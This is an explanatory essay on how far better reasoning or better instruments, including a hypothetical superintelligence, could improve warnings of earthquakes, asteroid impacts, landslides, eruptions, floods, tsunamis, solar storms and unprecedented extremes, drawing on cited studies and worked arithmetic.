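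ETAS draws every magnitude at random from the Gutenberg–Richter law, regardless of earlier earthquakes. Suppose it forecasts 50 aftershocks of at least magnitude 3 in the coming week. About one in a thousand of those should reach magnitude 6, so the chance of at least one that large is about 5%. An emergency manager could use that figure to decide whether to keep people out of damaged buildings, but couldn't tell from it which aftershock, if any, would reach magnitude 6.

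The ETAS model also explains foreshocks without any preparation phase. In this model, a foreshock is an earthquake that happens to trigger a larger one. Zhuang and Sornette find that foreshock statistics broadly agree with this account. Stockman and colleagues cite studies in which foreshocks depart from it, but Zhuang and Sornette think incomplete records and the choice of method could explain such departures. If ETAS is right, nobody can identify a foreshock until the larger earthquake happens.

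### Do neural networks forecast better?

Stockman and colleagues tested five neural models on Californian earthquakes from 1971 to 2021, and none beat ETAS overall, even though ETAS has only a handful of adjustable constants and neural networks trained on the same records seemed likely to find patterns it misses. An earlier test that other researchers used to compare such models left out the period around Japan's magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011 as an outlier, although people most need forecasts of large earthquakes and their aftershocks.

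Two of the neural models could produce daily forecasts like those that agencies issue. Stockman and colleagues simulated each day 10,000 times and checked whether the actual number of earthquakes fell within the expected range. ETAS passed on 88–96% of days, depending on the set of records, while the neural models passed on 0.5–88% of days.

The neural models did comparatively well in quiet periods. They did worst during large earthquake sequences, probably because none used the magnitudes of past earthquakes and some used only the last 20 events. The results therefore show that these designs were poor, but not whether the records contain more information than ETAS uses.

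Results from a newer model suggest that earthquake records contain slightly more predictive information than ETAS uses. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a neural network both the output of ETAS and the recent earthquake history. They tested its forecasts of earthquakes of at least magnitude 3 in the 2016–2017 sequence in central Italy. When the network was also given data on much smaller earthquakes, it forecast timing better than ETAS did. In the settings they compared most closely, it did better on 55–58% of individual earthquakes, where 50% would be a tie. Without the small earthquakes, most of this advantage disappeared.

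The network didn't forecast locations, and it forecast magnitudes no better than the Gutenberg–Richter law. We would expect the magnitude result if an earthquake's size depends on how its rupture spreads, but the result is weak evidence for this, because a list of times and magnitudes might omit whatever determines the size.

Zhuang and Sornette offer a way to think about the room for improvement. They measure predictability as the difference in uncertainty between completely random earthquakes and the real process, and divide it into three parts:

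total predictability = what ETAS captures + what a new model adds + what remains.

The last part is the headroom for a superintelligence. Nobody knows how large it is, because calculating it would require knowing the real process.

The clearest gain in these tests is a modest improvement in forecasting when earthquakes will occur within a sequence that has already started. That is less than some people expected ten years ago, when they claimed in 2016 that AI would make earthquakes as predictable as hurricanes. Hurricanes were also a poor comparison, because forecasters can track one by satellite for days before it reaches land, and seismologists have nothing similar to watch before most earthquakes.

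Stronger claims continue to appear. Nanjo, Rundle and colleagues (2026) claim in *Advance identification of where the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake would begin* that they identified the starting point of an earthquake in Japan beforehand. Even if they are right, a location is only part of a prediction. To judge the method, other researchers would need to know how often it picks places where no earthquake follows.

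### Seconds of warning

Early warning doesn't require prediction because it starts after the earthquake has begun. It works because earthquakes send out two main kinds of wave. P-waves are faster and usually do little damage, while the slower S-waves bring stronger shaking.

Typical speeds in the upper crust are about 6 km per second for P-waves and 3.5 km per second for S-waves. At a site 100 km from where the earthquake starts, they arrive after

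100/6 ≈ 16.7 seconds and 100/3.5 ≈ 28.6 seconds.

A sensor at the site could therefore give at most about 12 seconds' warning. A sensor near the fault can give more, because its radio or internet signal travels faster than both waves. Suppose the sensor is 10 km from the starting point. The P-wave reaches it after 1.7 seconds, and the system takes another 5 seconds to analyse the signal and send an alert. People at the site then get 28.6 − 6.7, or about 22 seconds' warning. Anyone within about 23 km of the starting point, where the shaking is often worst, gets no warning because the S-waves arrive before the alert.

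A superintelligence could shorten the 5 seconds of analysis, but even an instant alert from a sensor on the fault would give the site only 28.6 seconds of warning. A longer warning would require predicting the earthquake.

A superintelligent system might also be unable to predict how bad the shaking will be. A rupture that spreads at 3 km per second takes more than half a minute to travel 100 km. If its final size depends on patches of the fault it hasn't reached yet, the first alert can only give an estimate of its size so far and the odds that it will grow.

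### What a superintelligence would need

A superintelligence would need either a real precursor or much better measurements at depth to predict individual earthquakes rather than their odds. If the GPS signal reflects real slip, that slip is on average equivalent to a magnitude 6.3 earthquake spread over about two hours. Instruments in boreholes close to a fault might detect it before an individual earthquake. The superintelligence would still have to distinguish it from slow slip that no earthquake follows.

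Without a precursor to detect, a superintelligent system would need to know the stress and strength of the fault in enough detail to calculate where a rupture would start and stop. No existing instrument can map these across a whole fault. The system might invent one, but people or machines would still have to drill holes and install it along thousands of kilometres of faults.

Evidence could also show that neither precursors nor measurements at depth would be enough to predict earthquakes. If seismologists surrounded several faults with sensitive instruments and found that large earthquakes began exactly as small ones did, a useful precursor would become very unlikely. To test whether measurements at depth would help, researchers could simulate pairs of faults whose starting stresses differ by less than any instrument could detect. If one fault often produced a magnitude 5 earthquake and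 the other a magnitude 7, even an excellent map of the fault would give only odds. The answer would depend on how realistic the simulated faults were, as it does in similar weather experiments.

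## Which hazards already give long warning, and why?

In January 2025, astronomers named the day on which an asteroid might hit the Earth, almost eight years ahead. Nobody can name the day of a storm or an earthquake that far ahead. Volcanoes and unstable slopes often give days or weeks of warning, large rivers give days, and tsunamis give minutes or hours. Forecasters learn the most important fact about a solar storm less than an hour before it arrives. Warnings are longest when instruments can detect a hazard early and it then has far to travel or takes a long time to build up.

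### Asteroids are predictable once someone finds them

An asteroid moves through nearly empty space, mostly under the Sun's gravity, so astronomers can measure its position against the stars on several nights, fit an orbit and calculate where it will be for decades. These forecasts eventually fail, because sunlight pushes the asteroid slightly and a close pass by a planet magnifies any error. But the errors usually take decades or centuries to matter, compared with days in weather forecasts.

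Astronomers haven't found most of the asteroids that could do damage. NASA was tracking more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids in December 2025, according to Discover Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* (2026). These include nearly all of those wider than a kilometre, which could cause a global catastrophe, but fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region. Most smaller ones are unknown. In February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured about 1,500 people. Nobody detected it beforehand, because it approached from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes can't look.

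A superintelligence with the same telescopes would have missed it too. It might find some asteroids that current software overlooks in existing images, but it would need new instruments to find the rest. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, that will search closer to the Sun and detect dark asteroids by their heat.

### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) page *2024 YR4* (2026) notes that images from 25 December also show it. It passed closest to the Earth that day, so if it had been on a collision course, it would have hit before anyone noticed it. The asteroid is between 53 and 67 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city.

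Asteroid 2024 YR4's next dangerous approach to Earth was expected on 22 December 2032. According to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all*, the estimated chance of a collision rose from 1.2% to 2.3%, then 2.6%, and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. The estimate fell sharply within days, and AAS Nova's *An Update on Asteroid 2024 YR4 from JWST* (2025) put it at nearly zero by April.

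This pattern is normal, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1,060,000 km long, and that every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide and sits on the line, so the chance of a collision is 12,700/1,060,000, or 1.2%. New observations then shorten the line to 410,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. Further observations shorten the line to 100,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance is now about 13%, but if the Earth is off the end, the chance is zero. (In reality some points are likelier than others, but the effect is the same.)

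A rising estimate therefore doesn't mean the earlier estimates were wrong. If the odds are accurate, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1% will miss. Astronomers also gave Apophis, discovered in 2004, a slight chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 or 2036, and later observations ruled out both impacts, as ScienceAlert's *It's Official* (2026) recounts.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. It had become too faint to observe, and astronomers didn't expect to see it again until 2028. Then they calculated that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect it during two short periods in February 2026. NASA used those observations to rule out a lunar impact too. The asteroid will pass about 21,000 km from the Moon. All the uncertainty about 2032 was epistemic, and a few more measurements removed it. Astronomers found the chance to make those measurements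 through clever planning, but only because a sufficiently sensitive telescope was already in space.

### Why a small push needs years

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth. To make it miss, someone has to shift it by at least the Earth's radius, about 6,400 km. The most efficient way is usually to change its speed slightly along its orbit, so that it reaches the point where their orbits cross before or after the Earth does.

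If an asteroid on a roughly circular orbit travels at speed v, a small push Δv in the direction of travel makes every later orbit longer by a fraction 3Δv/v. After a time t, the asteroid is late by 3Δv·t/v. Since it travels at speed v, it is then behind its old position by

distance = 3·Δv·t.

A push of 1 cm per second takes just under seven years to move an asteroid 6,400 km off course. With one year's warning, the push would have to be about 7 cm per second. With a month's warning, the change in the orbit has too little time to build up, and the asteroid needs a push of about 2.5 metres per second. These are minimum figures, because the Earth's gravity pulls in asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss, and engineers also need time to build a spacecraft and fly it there. The B612 Foundation's *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* uses many simulated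 impacts to show that deflection gets harder the longer people wait, though it can work with as little as ten years' warning.

NASA tested the method on 26 September 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that circles a larger one called Didymos. Each orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich, 2023) reports that the crash shortened this by 33 minutes, give or take one minute. If Dimorphos had simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, the change would have been about 7 minutes. Most of the effect came from rock that the crash threw backwards, which pushed the asteroid the other way.

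*Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues, 2023) calculates that the impact slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres per second. By the formula above, the same change in speed would take about 25 years to shift a lone asteroid orbiting the Sun by the Earth's radius. A real mission would need a heavier spacecraft, several spacecraft or a smaller target.

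The crash also changed the pair's orbit around the Sun. O'Neill (2026), in *NASA’s DART mission changed orbit of asteroid Didymos around sun*, reports that their speed changed by 11.7 millionths of a metre per second, which shortened their 770-day orbit by 0.15 seconds. Over ten years, that shifts their position by roughly 11 km. Didymos was never a threat, and the measurement mainly shows how precisely astronomers can track an asteroid.

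They can't yet predict as precisely how an asteroid will respond to a collision. The momentum enhancement factor, β, is the total push on the asteroid divided by the push from the spacecraft alone. Simulations and laboratory tests had put it between about 1 and 6. Cheng and colleagues estimated 2.2 to 4.9 for Dimorphos, depending on its density, which nobody had measured. With a larger β, the same spacecraft can prevent an impact with less warning, so this uncertainty matters when planning a deflection.

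The European spacecraft Hera reached Dimorphos in late 2026 to study the damage. Scientists had disagreed about whether the crash left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or did neither. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that one face is now a flattened crater as wide as the asteroid itself, that Dimorphos is tumbling, and that hundreds of boulders orbit the pair. Hera will also measure Dimorphos's mass, which should narrow the range for β, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). A superintelligence planning a deflection would probably send a similar mission first, which would use some of the lead time.

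### Slopes that speed up before they fall

The Swiss village of Blatten was almost empty when a large part of the Birch Glacier collapsed on 28 May 2025, along with the rock on top of it. Global Geneva reports that the collapse buried 90% of the village's buildings within five minutes.

The first sign of the Birch Glacier's collapse at Blatten came on 14 May 2025, when a local resident trained to watch the slopes for the avalanche service reported a small rockfall, according to *Alpine communities face uncertain future after 2025 glacier collapse* (2025). The authorities began to take precautions within days and evacuated all 300 residents on 19 May. That day and the next, about 1.5 million cubic metres of rock slid onto the glacier, and by 22 May the extra weight was moving it 0.5 to 0.8 metres a day. The glacier collapsed on 28 May, and one person was reported missing. WSL's *What glacier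 researchers know about the collapse of the Birch Glacier* credits monitoring and the early evacuation with largely preventing a tragedy like the one at Kolka, in the Russian Caucasus, where a glacier collapse killed 125 people in 2002.

Close observation allowed Blatten to evacuate nine days before the collapse, without a dated prediction or a full explanation. *What ETH researchers know about the collapse of the Birch Glacier* (2025) reports that Daniel Farinotti, a glaciologist at ETH Zurich, said afterwards that the exact causes were far from fully understood. The canton's hazard map had been little help either. It covered events likely to happen at least once in 300 years, and Blatten wasn't on it because officials thought a collapse of this kind was much rarer (*2025 Blatten glacier collapse*).

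Slopes often give signs because they weaken gradually. As cracks grow and join, the unbroken rock carries more of the load, so it cracks faster. In a common model, acceleration is proportional to the square of the speed v, which gives

1/v = A·(T − t),

where t is the time now, T is the time of collapse and A is a constant for the slope. If geologists plot 1/v each day, the points fall on a straight line that reaches zero at the moment of collapse. For example, suppose that a slope moves at half a metre a day on Monday and one metre a day on Wednesday. Then 1/v has fallen from 2 to 1 in two days, and the model puts the collapse on Friday.

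Real slopes don't follow the line so neatly. Rain can speed one up for a week before it dries out and slows down again. In Norway, authorities evacuated residents below Veslemannen, an unstable mountainside, 16 times before it fell in September 2019. Each evacuation was reasonable given how fast the rock was moving, but 15 of them ended without a collapse. Waiting for a more certain sign can leave too little time. Eos (2025) reports that a seismometer at Blatten recorded a stronger signal for about two minutes before the collapse. That wouldn't have been enough time to empty the village, and the article has only a speculative explanation for the signal.

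Most slopes have no instruments at all. After the rockfalls at Blatten, the Swiss government announced plans for a national system to detect ground movement by satellite, according to The Watchers' *Rapid glacier movement and landslides at Birch Glacier force evacuation* (2025). Satellites can find slopes that creep for months, but they will be less useful for the shallow mudslides that heavy rain sets off within hours. Warnings of those mudslides depend mainly on the rain forecast.

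### Volcanoes that stir without erupting

Rising magma causes small earthquakes by breaking rock, makes the ground swell and releases gas. Volcanologists can detect these signs with seismometers, satellites and gas sensors, whereas seismologists have no such reliable signs to watch for on a fault. At Pinatubo in the Philippines, steam explosions began on 2 April 1991 and the main eruption came on 15 June. In those ten weeks, scientists brought in instruments and the authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people.

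But magma often stops on the way up, and the early signs can look the same whether it stops or not. In 1976, the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people from around the volcano La Soufrière for several months. The volcano produced steam explosions but not the large eruption the authorities feared.

Steam can also cause an eruption with hardly any warning. If hot gas heats water trapped near the surface, the water can flash into steam and burst through the rock without any new magma reaching the surface. This happened at Mount Ontake in Japan in September 2014, when the volcano was at its lowest alert level. The tremor started only about 11 minutes before the eruption, and 63 hikers died or went missing. A burst of small earthquakes had occurred about two weeks earlier, but volcanoes often have such bursts without erupting.

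Better analysis might help with these cases. Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues (2020) trained a program on seismic records from Whakaari, a volcano in New Zealand, and found that it would have raised an alert about 16 hours before the December 2019 eruption, which killed 22 people. The records therefore seem to have contained a sign that people missed. But this was a test on past data, and the program would also have raised false alerts. Each volcano behaves differently and may erupt only a few times in a century, so even a superintelligence would have few examples to learn from. Many active volcanoes also have few instruments or none.

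### Rivers without gauges

To forecast a flood, hydrologists need to know how much rain has fallen, how wet the soil is, how much snow is melting and how high the river already is. A flood peak that moves at 1.5 metres per second covers about 130 km a day, so a gauge that far upstream gives a town a day's warning without any weather forecast. Large rivers can give a week's warning or more. On a steep stream, the water may arrive within an hour of the rain. A longer warning requires a forecast of the rain itself, and forecasts of thunderstorm rain are unreliable beyond a day or two.

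Most of the world's rivers have no gauge, and a hydrological model normally needs years of gauge readings to adjust it to a particular river. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, trained a neural network on readings from 5,680 gauges worldwide. The network learned how a river's response to rain depends on features such as slope, soil and climate, which are known even for rivers without gauges. To test it, the researchers withheld some of the gauges and treated those rivers as ungauged.

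The neural network's five-day forecasts were about as reliable as same-day estimates from GloFAS, Europe's global flood forecasting system. It also did about as well on floods that come once in five years as GloFAS did on floods that come once a year. This is some of the clearest evidence in this field that better reasoning can partly replace missing instruments. The network still needed thousands of gauges elsewhere to learn from, and it depends on weather forecasts. If the river town's ungauged tributary behaves like rivers in the network's training data, the town could get several days' notice of a widespread flood, but much less notice of a cloudburst over one hillside.

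### Tsunamis have a speed limit

Most tsunamis start when an earthquake suddenly lifts or drops the seabed. In water of depth h, the wave travels at a speed of √(g·h), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In an ocean 4 km deep, the speed is about 200 metres per second, or 700 km per hour, so a tsunami from Chile takes around 15 hours to reach Hawaii. Seismometers detect the earthquake within minutes, and pressure sensors on the seabed measure the passing wave. Forecasters then have hours to calculate how high the wave will be at each harbour.

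People near the source of a tsunami have far less time. If the fault is 100 km offshore and the water averages 1 km deep, the wave arrives in about 17 minutes. The warning can't start before the earthquake does, but faster analysis could save a few of those minutes, and seabed sensors close to the fault could show sooner whether a large wave is coming.

Some tsunamis occur without an earthquake. In December 2018, part of the Indonesian volcano Anak Krakatau slid into the sea and caused a tsunami that killed more than 400 people. Indonesia's warning system was designed to detect earthquakes, so it gave no warning. Sensors on the volcano and in the surrounding water might have provided one.

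### Solar storms and the direction of a magnetic field

The most damaging solar storms come from clouds of charged gas that the Sun throws out. These storms can disrupt satellites and induce currents in power lines. Space telescopes can detect a cloud as it leaves the Sun, and the cloud then takes between about 15 hours and several days to reach the Earth. Satellite and power grid operators therefore often know a day or more ahead that a cloud is probably coming.

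The harm done by a cloud of plasma from the Sun depends largely on the direction of the magnetic field inside it. If the field points north, the same way as the Earth's field on the side facing the Sun, the Earth deflects most of the cloud's energy. If it points south, the two fields connect and much more energy gets in. Telescopes can photograph the cloud because its electrons scatter sunlight, but these pictures don't show the direction of the field. A spacecraft has to be inside the cloud to measure that reliably.

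The spacecraft that do this stay about 1.5 million km from the Earth towards the Sun, where the combined gravity of the two lets them keep pace with the Earth. A cloud moving at 500 km per second covers that distance in 50 minutes, and an extreme one moving at 2,000 km per second takes about 12 minutes. A spacecraft ten times further out would give roughly eight hours' warning of the slower cloud and two hours' warning of the faster one. At that distance, though, it would normally orbit the Sun faster than the Earth does and drift out of line, so constant coverage would take several spacecraft or continuous propulsion. The field may also change on its way from the spacecraft to the Earth.

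A superintelligence might estimate the field's direction earlier from magnetic maps of the Sun's surface, which show how the field was twisted before the eruption. Physicists already try this, but with limited success because clouds can rotate and collide with other material on the way. Nobody knows how much better the estimates could get with existing data. Solar flares, the flashes of radiation that often accompany these clouds, give no such warning because their X-rays travel at the speed of light and reach the Earth just as the flare becomes visible.

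### More intelligence or more instruments?

More intelligence would probably improve forecasts of river floods the most. Nearing and colleagues' neural network made much better forecasts from mostly existing data, and a more capable system could plausibly improve on them until the accuracy of the rain forecast became the limit. Eruption forecasts would probably improve the second most, because seismic records seem to contain signs that people have missed. The evidence for this is weaker, though, and there will still be false alarms.

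Asteroid warnings would improve most with more instruments, since astronomers can already calculate an object's orbit once they have found it. Warnings of solar storms and of landslides on unmonitored slopes also depend more on adding instruments than on better reasoning. For people living beside an offshore fault, neither better instruments nor better reasoning would add more than minutes to a tsunami warning, so their safety depends on reaching high ground quickly.

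| Hazard | What people must observe | Usual warning today | What limits it | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Position on several nights | Years to decades if found; often none if not | Most smaller asteroids are undiscovered | Sensors |
| Volcanoes | Earthquakes, swelling, gas | Days to months; minutes or none for steam explosions | Magma may stop rising; steam gives few signs | Sensors where there are none; elsewhere reasoning and physics |
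| Landslides | Speed of the slope, rain | Days to weeks on monitored slopes; hours or none elsewhere | Few slopes have instruments; many speed up and then slow down | Sensors |
| River floods | Rain, soil moisture, snow, river level | Days on large rivers; hours or less on steep streams | Missing gauges, then the rain forecast | Reasoning on large rivers; physics on small ones |
| Tsunamis | The earthquake and the wave at sea | Hours across an ocean; minutes near the source | The wave's travel time | Physics near the source; sensors for landslide tsunamis |
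| Solar storms | Speed of the cloud and direction of its field | One to three days for arrival; 10 to 60 minutes for the field | Only a spacecraft inside the cloud can measure the field reliably | Sensors |

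## Can a disaster that has never happened before be foreseen?

Forecasters learn about floods and aftershocks from thousands of earlier ones. They have no such examples for an unprecedented event, which is more extreme than anything on record or different in kind. Researchers call such an event a "gray swan" if it is physically foreseeable. Foreseeing it can mean working out that it could happen, estimating how likely it is, or saying when it will happen. A superintelligence might work out that an event could happen but fail to estimate its likelihood or predict its timing.

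### What a blank record shows

Suppose that in 100 years of records the river has never overtopped the town's embankment. Let p be the chance that it will do so in any one year, and assume that p never changes and that the years are independent. The chance of a century without a flood is then (1 − p)^100. The larger p is, the more surprising a blank century would be. To find the value of p at which its chance falls to 5%, we solve

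(1 − p)^100 = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives 100·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/100, or 3% a year.

Under the "rule of three", if an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit on its chance per trial is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

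The true chance could be far below 3%, or even zero. To show from the record alone that it is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the town would need 30,000 years without a flood, and the river and climate would not stay the same for that long.

It is even harder to get a single best estimate from a record with no disasters. If the council starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its estimate after a century without a disaster is 1/102, or about 1%. Another standard starting assumption gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such supposedly neutral assumptions can give conflicting advice, and that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire. For example, the council might list five independent dangers that have not occurred in a century and assign each the upper limit of 3% a year. If those figures were right,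 the chance of a century without any of the five would be about one in four million.

The paper recommends using all the available information instead. A geologist might find a layer of river sand under the town's fields, left by a great flood 900 years ago. A hydrologist might calculate how much water the valley could collect in the worst plausible storm. A superintelligence would probably combine such evidence better than people do, but somebody has to collect it first.

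### Checking a forecaster on rare events

Suppose a superintelligence puts the chance of a flood over the embankment at 1 in 1,000 a year, while the town's engineers put it at 1 in 100. A century without a flood is only about 2.5 times more likely if the superintelligence is right than if the engineers are. The town council would need about 300 years without a flood to reject the engineers' figure at the 5% level. It therefore can't learn from the town's own flood record which forecaster to believe in time to decide how high to build the embankment.

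A dated prediction is easier to check. If such floods come once in 1,000 years, the chance that one arrives in a particular week is about 1 in 52,000. Naming the right week would be very strong evidence of skill, unless the forecaster had also named many weeks in which no flood came.

Scores for probabilistic forecasts don't solve the problem of small samples. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For an event that happens on 1% of days, a forecaster who always gives the correct 1% scores 0.0099 on average, while one who always says 0% scores 0.0100. The difference is so small that it takes a great many days to tell the two forecasters apart.

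If we judge forecasts only on the days when the event happened, someone who predicted disaster every day would score perfectly. Good forecasts would also look bad. If a forecaster's average estimate is 38°C, it will be at least four degrees too low on every day that reached 42°C, even if the forecaster had judged the odds perfectly.

Pooling data from many places provides more cases. A thousand towns with independent floods produce as many town-years of evidence in one year as a single town does in a thousand. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) did this with temperature and wind. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into a grid and found each cell's record for each calendar month between 1979 and 2021. They scored forecasts for 710 times in 2022, whether or not a record was broken.

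Pooling has limits, though. One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells, which is closer to one test than to hundreds. A forecaster can also get a good pooled score while overestimating the risk in some places and underestimating it in others. And pooling doesn't help with a disaster that could happen in only one place, such as the collapse of a particular ocean current.

### Simulating what the record lacks

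The equations in a physics-based model apply to record-breaking events as well as to smaller ones. A modeller can therefore simulate thousands of years of today's climate and count the floods larger than any on record. This takes a lot of computing, most of which goes to simulating ordinary weather.

Rare-event sampling reduces the computation needed to study extreme weather. The modeller starts many simulations, stops those heading for ordinary weather, and makes slightly altered copies of those heading for an extreme. If each round keeps half of the simulations, those left after ten rounds represent about one in a thousand of the original possibilities (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The modeller can therefore study a one-in-a-thousand event without running thousands of complete simulations for each example. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines this method with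 a climate model and a fast AI imitation of that model.

Modellers can also simulate a worse version of a real storm. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) starts from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Hakim and Agrawal made small changes to its starting conditions until the simulated storm turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, which normally means stronger winds. They found similar storms when they started from four other hurricanes.

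A city could use a simulated storm to test its evacuation plan. The simulation shows that such a storm is possible according to the model, but not how often to expect one. It also can't account for processes that the modellers left out, and there may be no real storm of that strength to check it against.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

AI weather models learn from past weather, so they may not be able to forecast anything more extreme. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing the strongest storms from the training data of a model called FourCastNet.

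They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. For a second, they removed every moment when a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above existed anywhere in the tropics. This removed about a quarter of the data, so they trained a third version with a quarter removed at random but the strong storms left in. They then tested each version's forecasts of 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

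The version trained without strong storms forecast ordinary weather and storm tracks about as well as the others, but it badly underestimated how strong storms would become. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. A coastal town relying on that forecast would have prepared for a Category 3 storm and been hit by a Category 5. The version with random data removed did nearly as well as the full version, so the smaller amount of data didn't cause the errors.

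In a further test, Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The resulting models forecast strong storms in that basin much better than the model trained without strong storms from any basin. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of a model trained on all the data. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, but it couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. Training on powerful storms outside the tropics, which have equally low pressure but draw their energy from a different source, didn't help either.

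Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about heat, cold and wind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Three AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and the errors grew with the size of the record. In a press release, KIT (2026), the German institute involved, called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

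Two studies from October 2026 challenge that conclusion. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested produce a single forecast and learn by minimising squared error, so they tend to predict the average of the possible outcomes. As in the 42°C example, that average will be too low on days that turn out to be extreme. Newer AI models produce ensembles, which can give a record a 10% chance even when the average forecast is well below it. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time from two to ten days. As they moved the threshold further beyond the old record, the advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind.

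*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also tested heat forecasts for 2022. It compared two AI ensembles with two versions of ECMWF's ensemble, one uncorrected and one with a standard statistical correction.

| Ensemble | Share of heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records observed for every 100 forecast |
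|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) | 148 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 72 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% | 97 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% | About 95 |

The correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's complete misses, which means that many of those misses happened because its forecasts were too cool or too close together. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. The AI ensembles avoided both errors.

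Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble forecast extreme heat records too often, while Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast them too rarely. The two studies checked the forecasts against different reconstructions of the weather, which may explain the disagreement. In a test of older AI models by Van Velthoven and colleagues, changing only the reconstruction could reverse the models' ranking.

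These results don't overturn Sun and colleagues' experiment. Record heat in one place may be ordinary somewhere else, so the AI models had probably seen similar conditions during training, just as FourCastNet had when it could learn from another ocean. Tropical cyclones also remain difficult. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that WeatherNext 2, under its research name FGN, located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble did. But it tended to underestimate the storms' strongest winds, which ECMWF's ensemble estimated more accurately. A more direct test would be to hide the strongest storms from the new ensembles during training, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet.

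A superintelligence could use the equations of fluid motion, which apply to storms of any strength, instead of learning about storms only from examples. Sun and colleagues' result therefore shows a risk of learning only from examples and doesn't establish a limit on intelligence in general.

### Can anyone date a climate tipping point?

Some parts of the climate might shift abruptly to a different state once warming passes a threshold. One is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water north and helps keep Europe mild. No one has measured an AMOC collapse as it happened, but some researchers have tried to predict the date of one from the currents' recent behaviour.

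They look for a loss of stability. A marble in a steep bowl returns quickly to the bottom after a nudge, and more slowly if the bowl is shallow. Similarly, a climate system may recover more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. Its fluctuations then become larger, and each reading resembles the previous one more closely. In the simplest model, the state x changes as

dx/dt = −b(x² − α),

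where b is a constant and α measures how far the system is from tipping. The stable state is x = √α, and the system returns to it at a rate γ = 2b√α. If α falls steadily, γ² falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point. Geologists use the same kind of extrapolation when they plot the speed of a slope to estimate when it will collapse.

The predicted date is very sensitive to errors. If γ² has fallen from 4 to 3 in the past century, the line reaches zero 300 years from now. But if the latest value of γ is wrong by 5% in either direction, the date could be anywhere from about 210 to 480 years away.

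In 2023, two researchers applied a related method to sea surface temperatures and predicted that the AMOC would tip around the middle of this century. ScienceBlog gives the range of earlier estimates as 2025 to 2095. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested that method and two others on artificial data from a system that couldn't tip. Across 10,000 trials, the 2023 method always predicted a date for a collapse. A second method did so in about three-quarters of trials, and a third in about half.

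The methods assume that a tipping point exists and estimate its date. They also assume that the pressure on the system will keep rising as it has in the past, although future emissions depend on what people do. Surface temperature is only an indirect sign of conditions in the deep ocean, and nineteenth-century measurements are sparse. TerraDaily reports that when Ben-Yami and colleagues used other temperature data and other ways of inferring the current's strength, the predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

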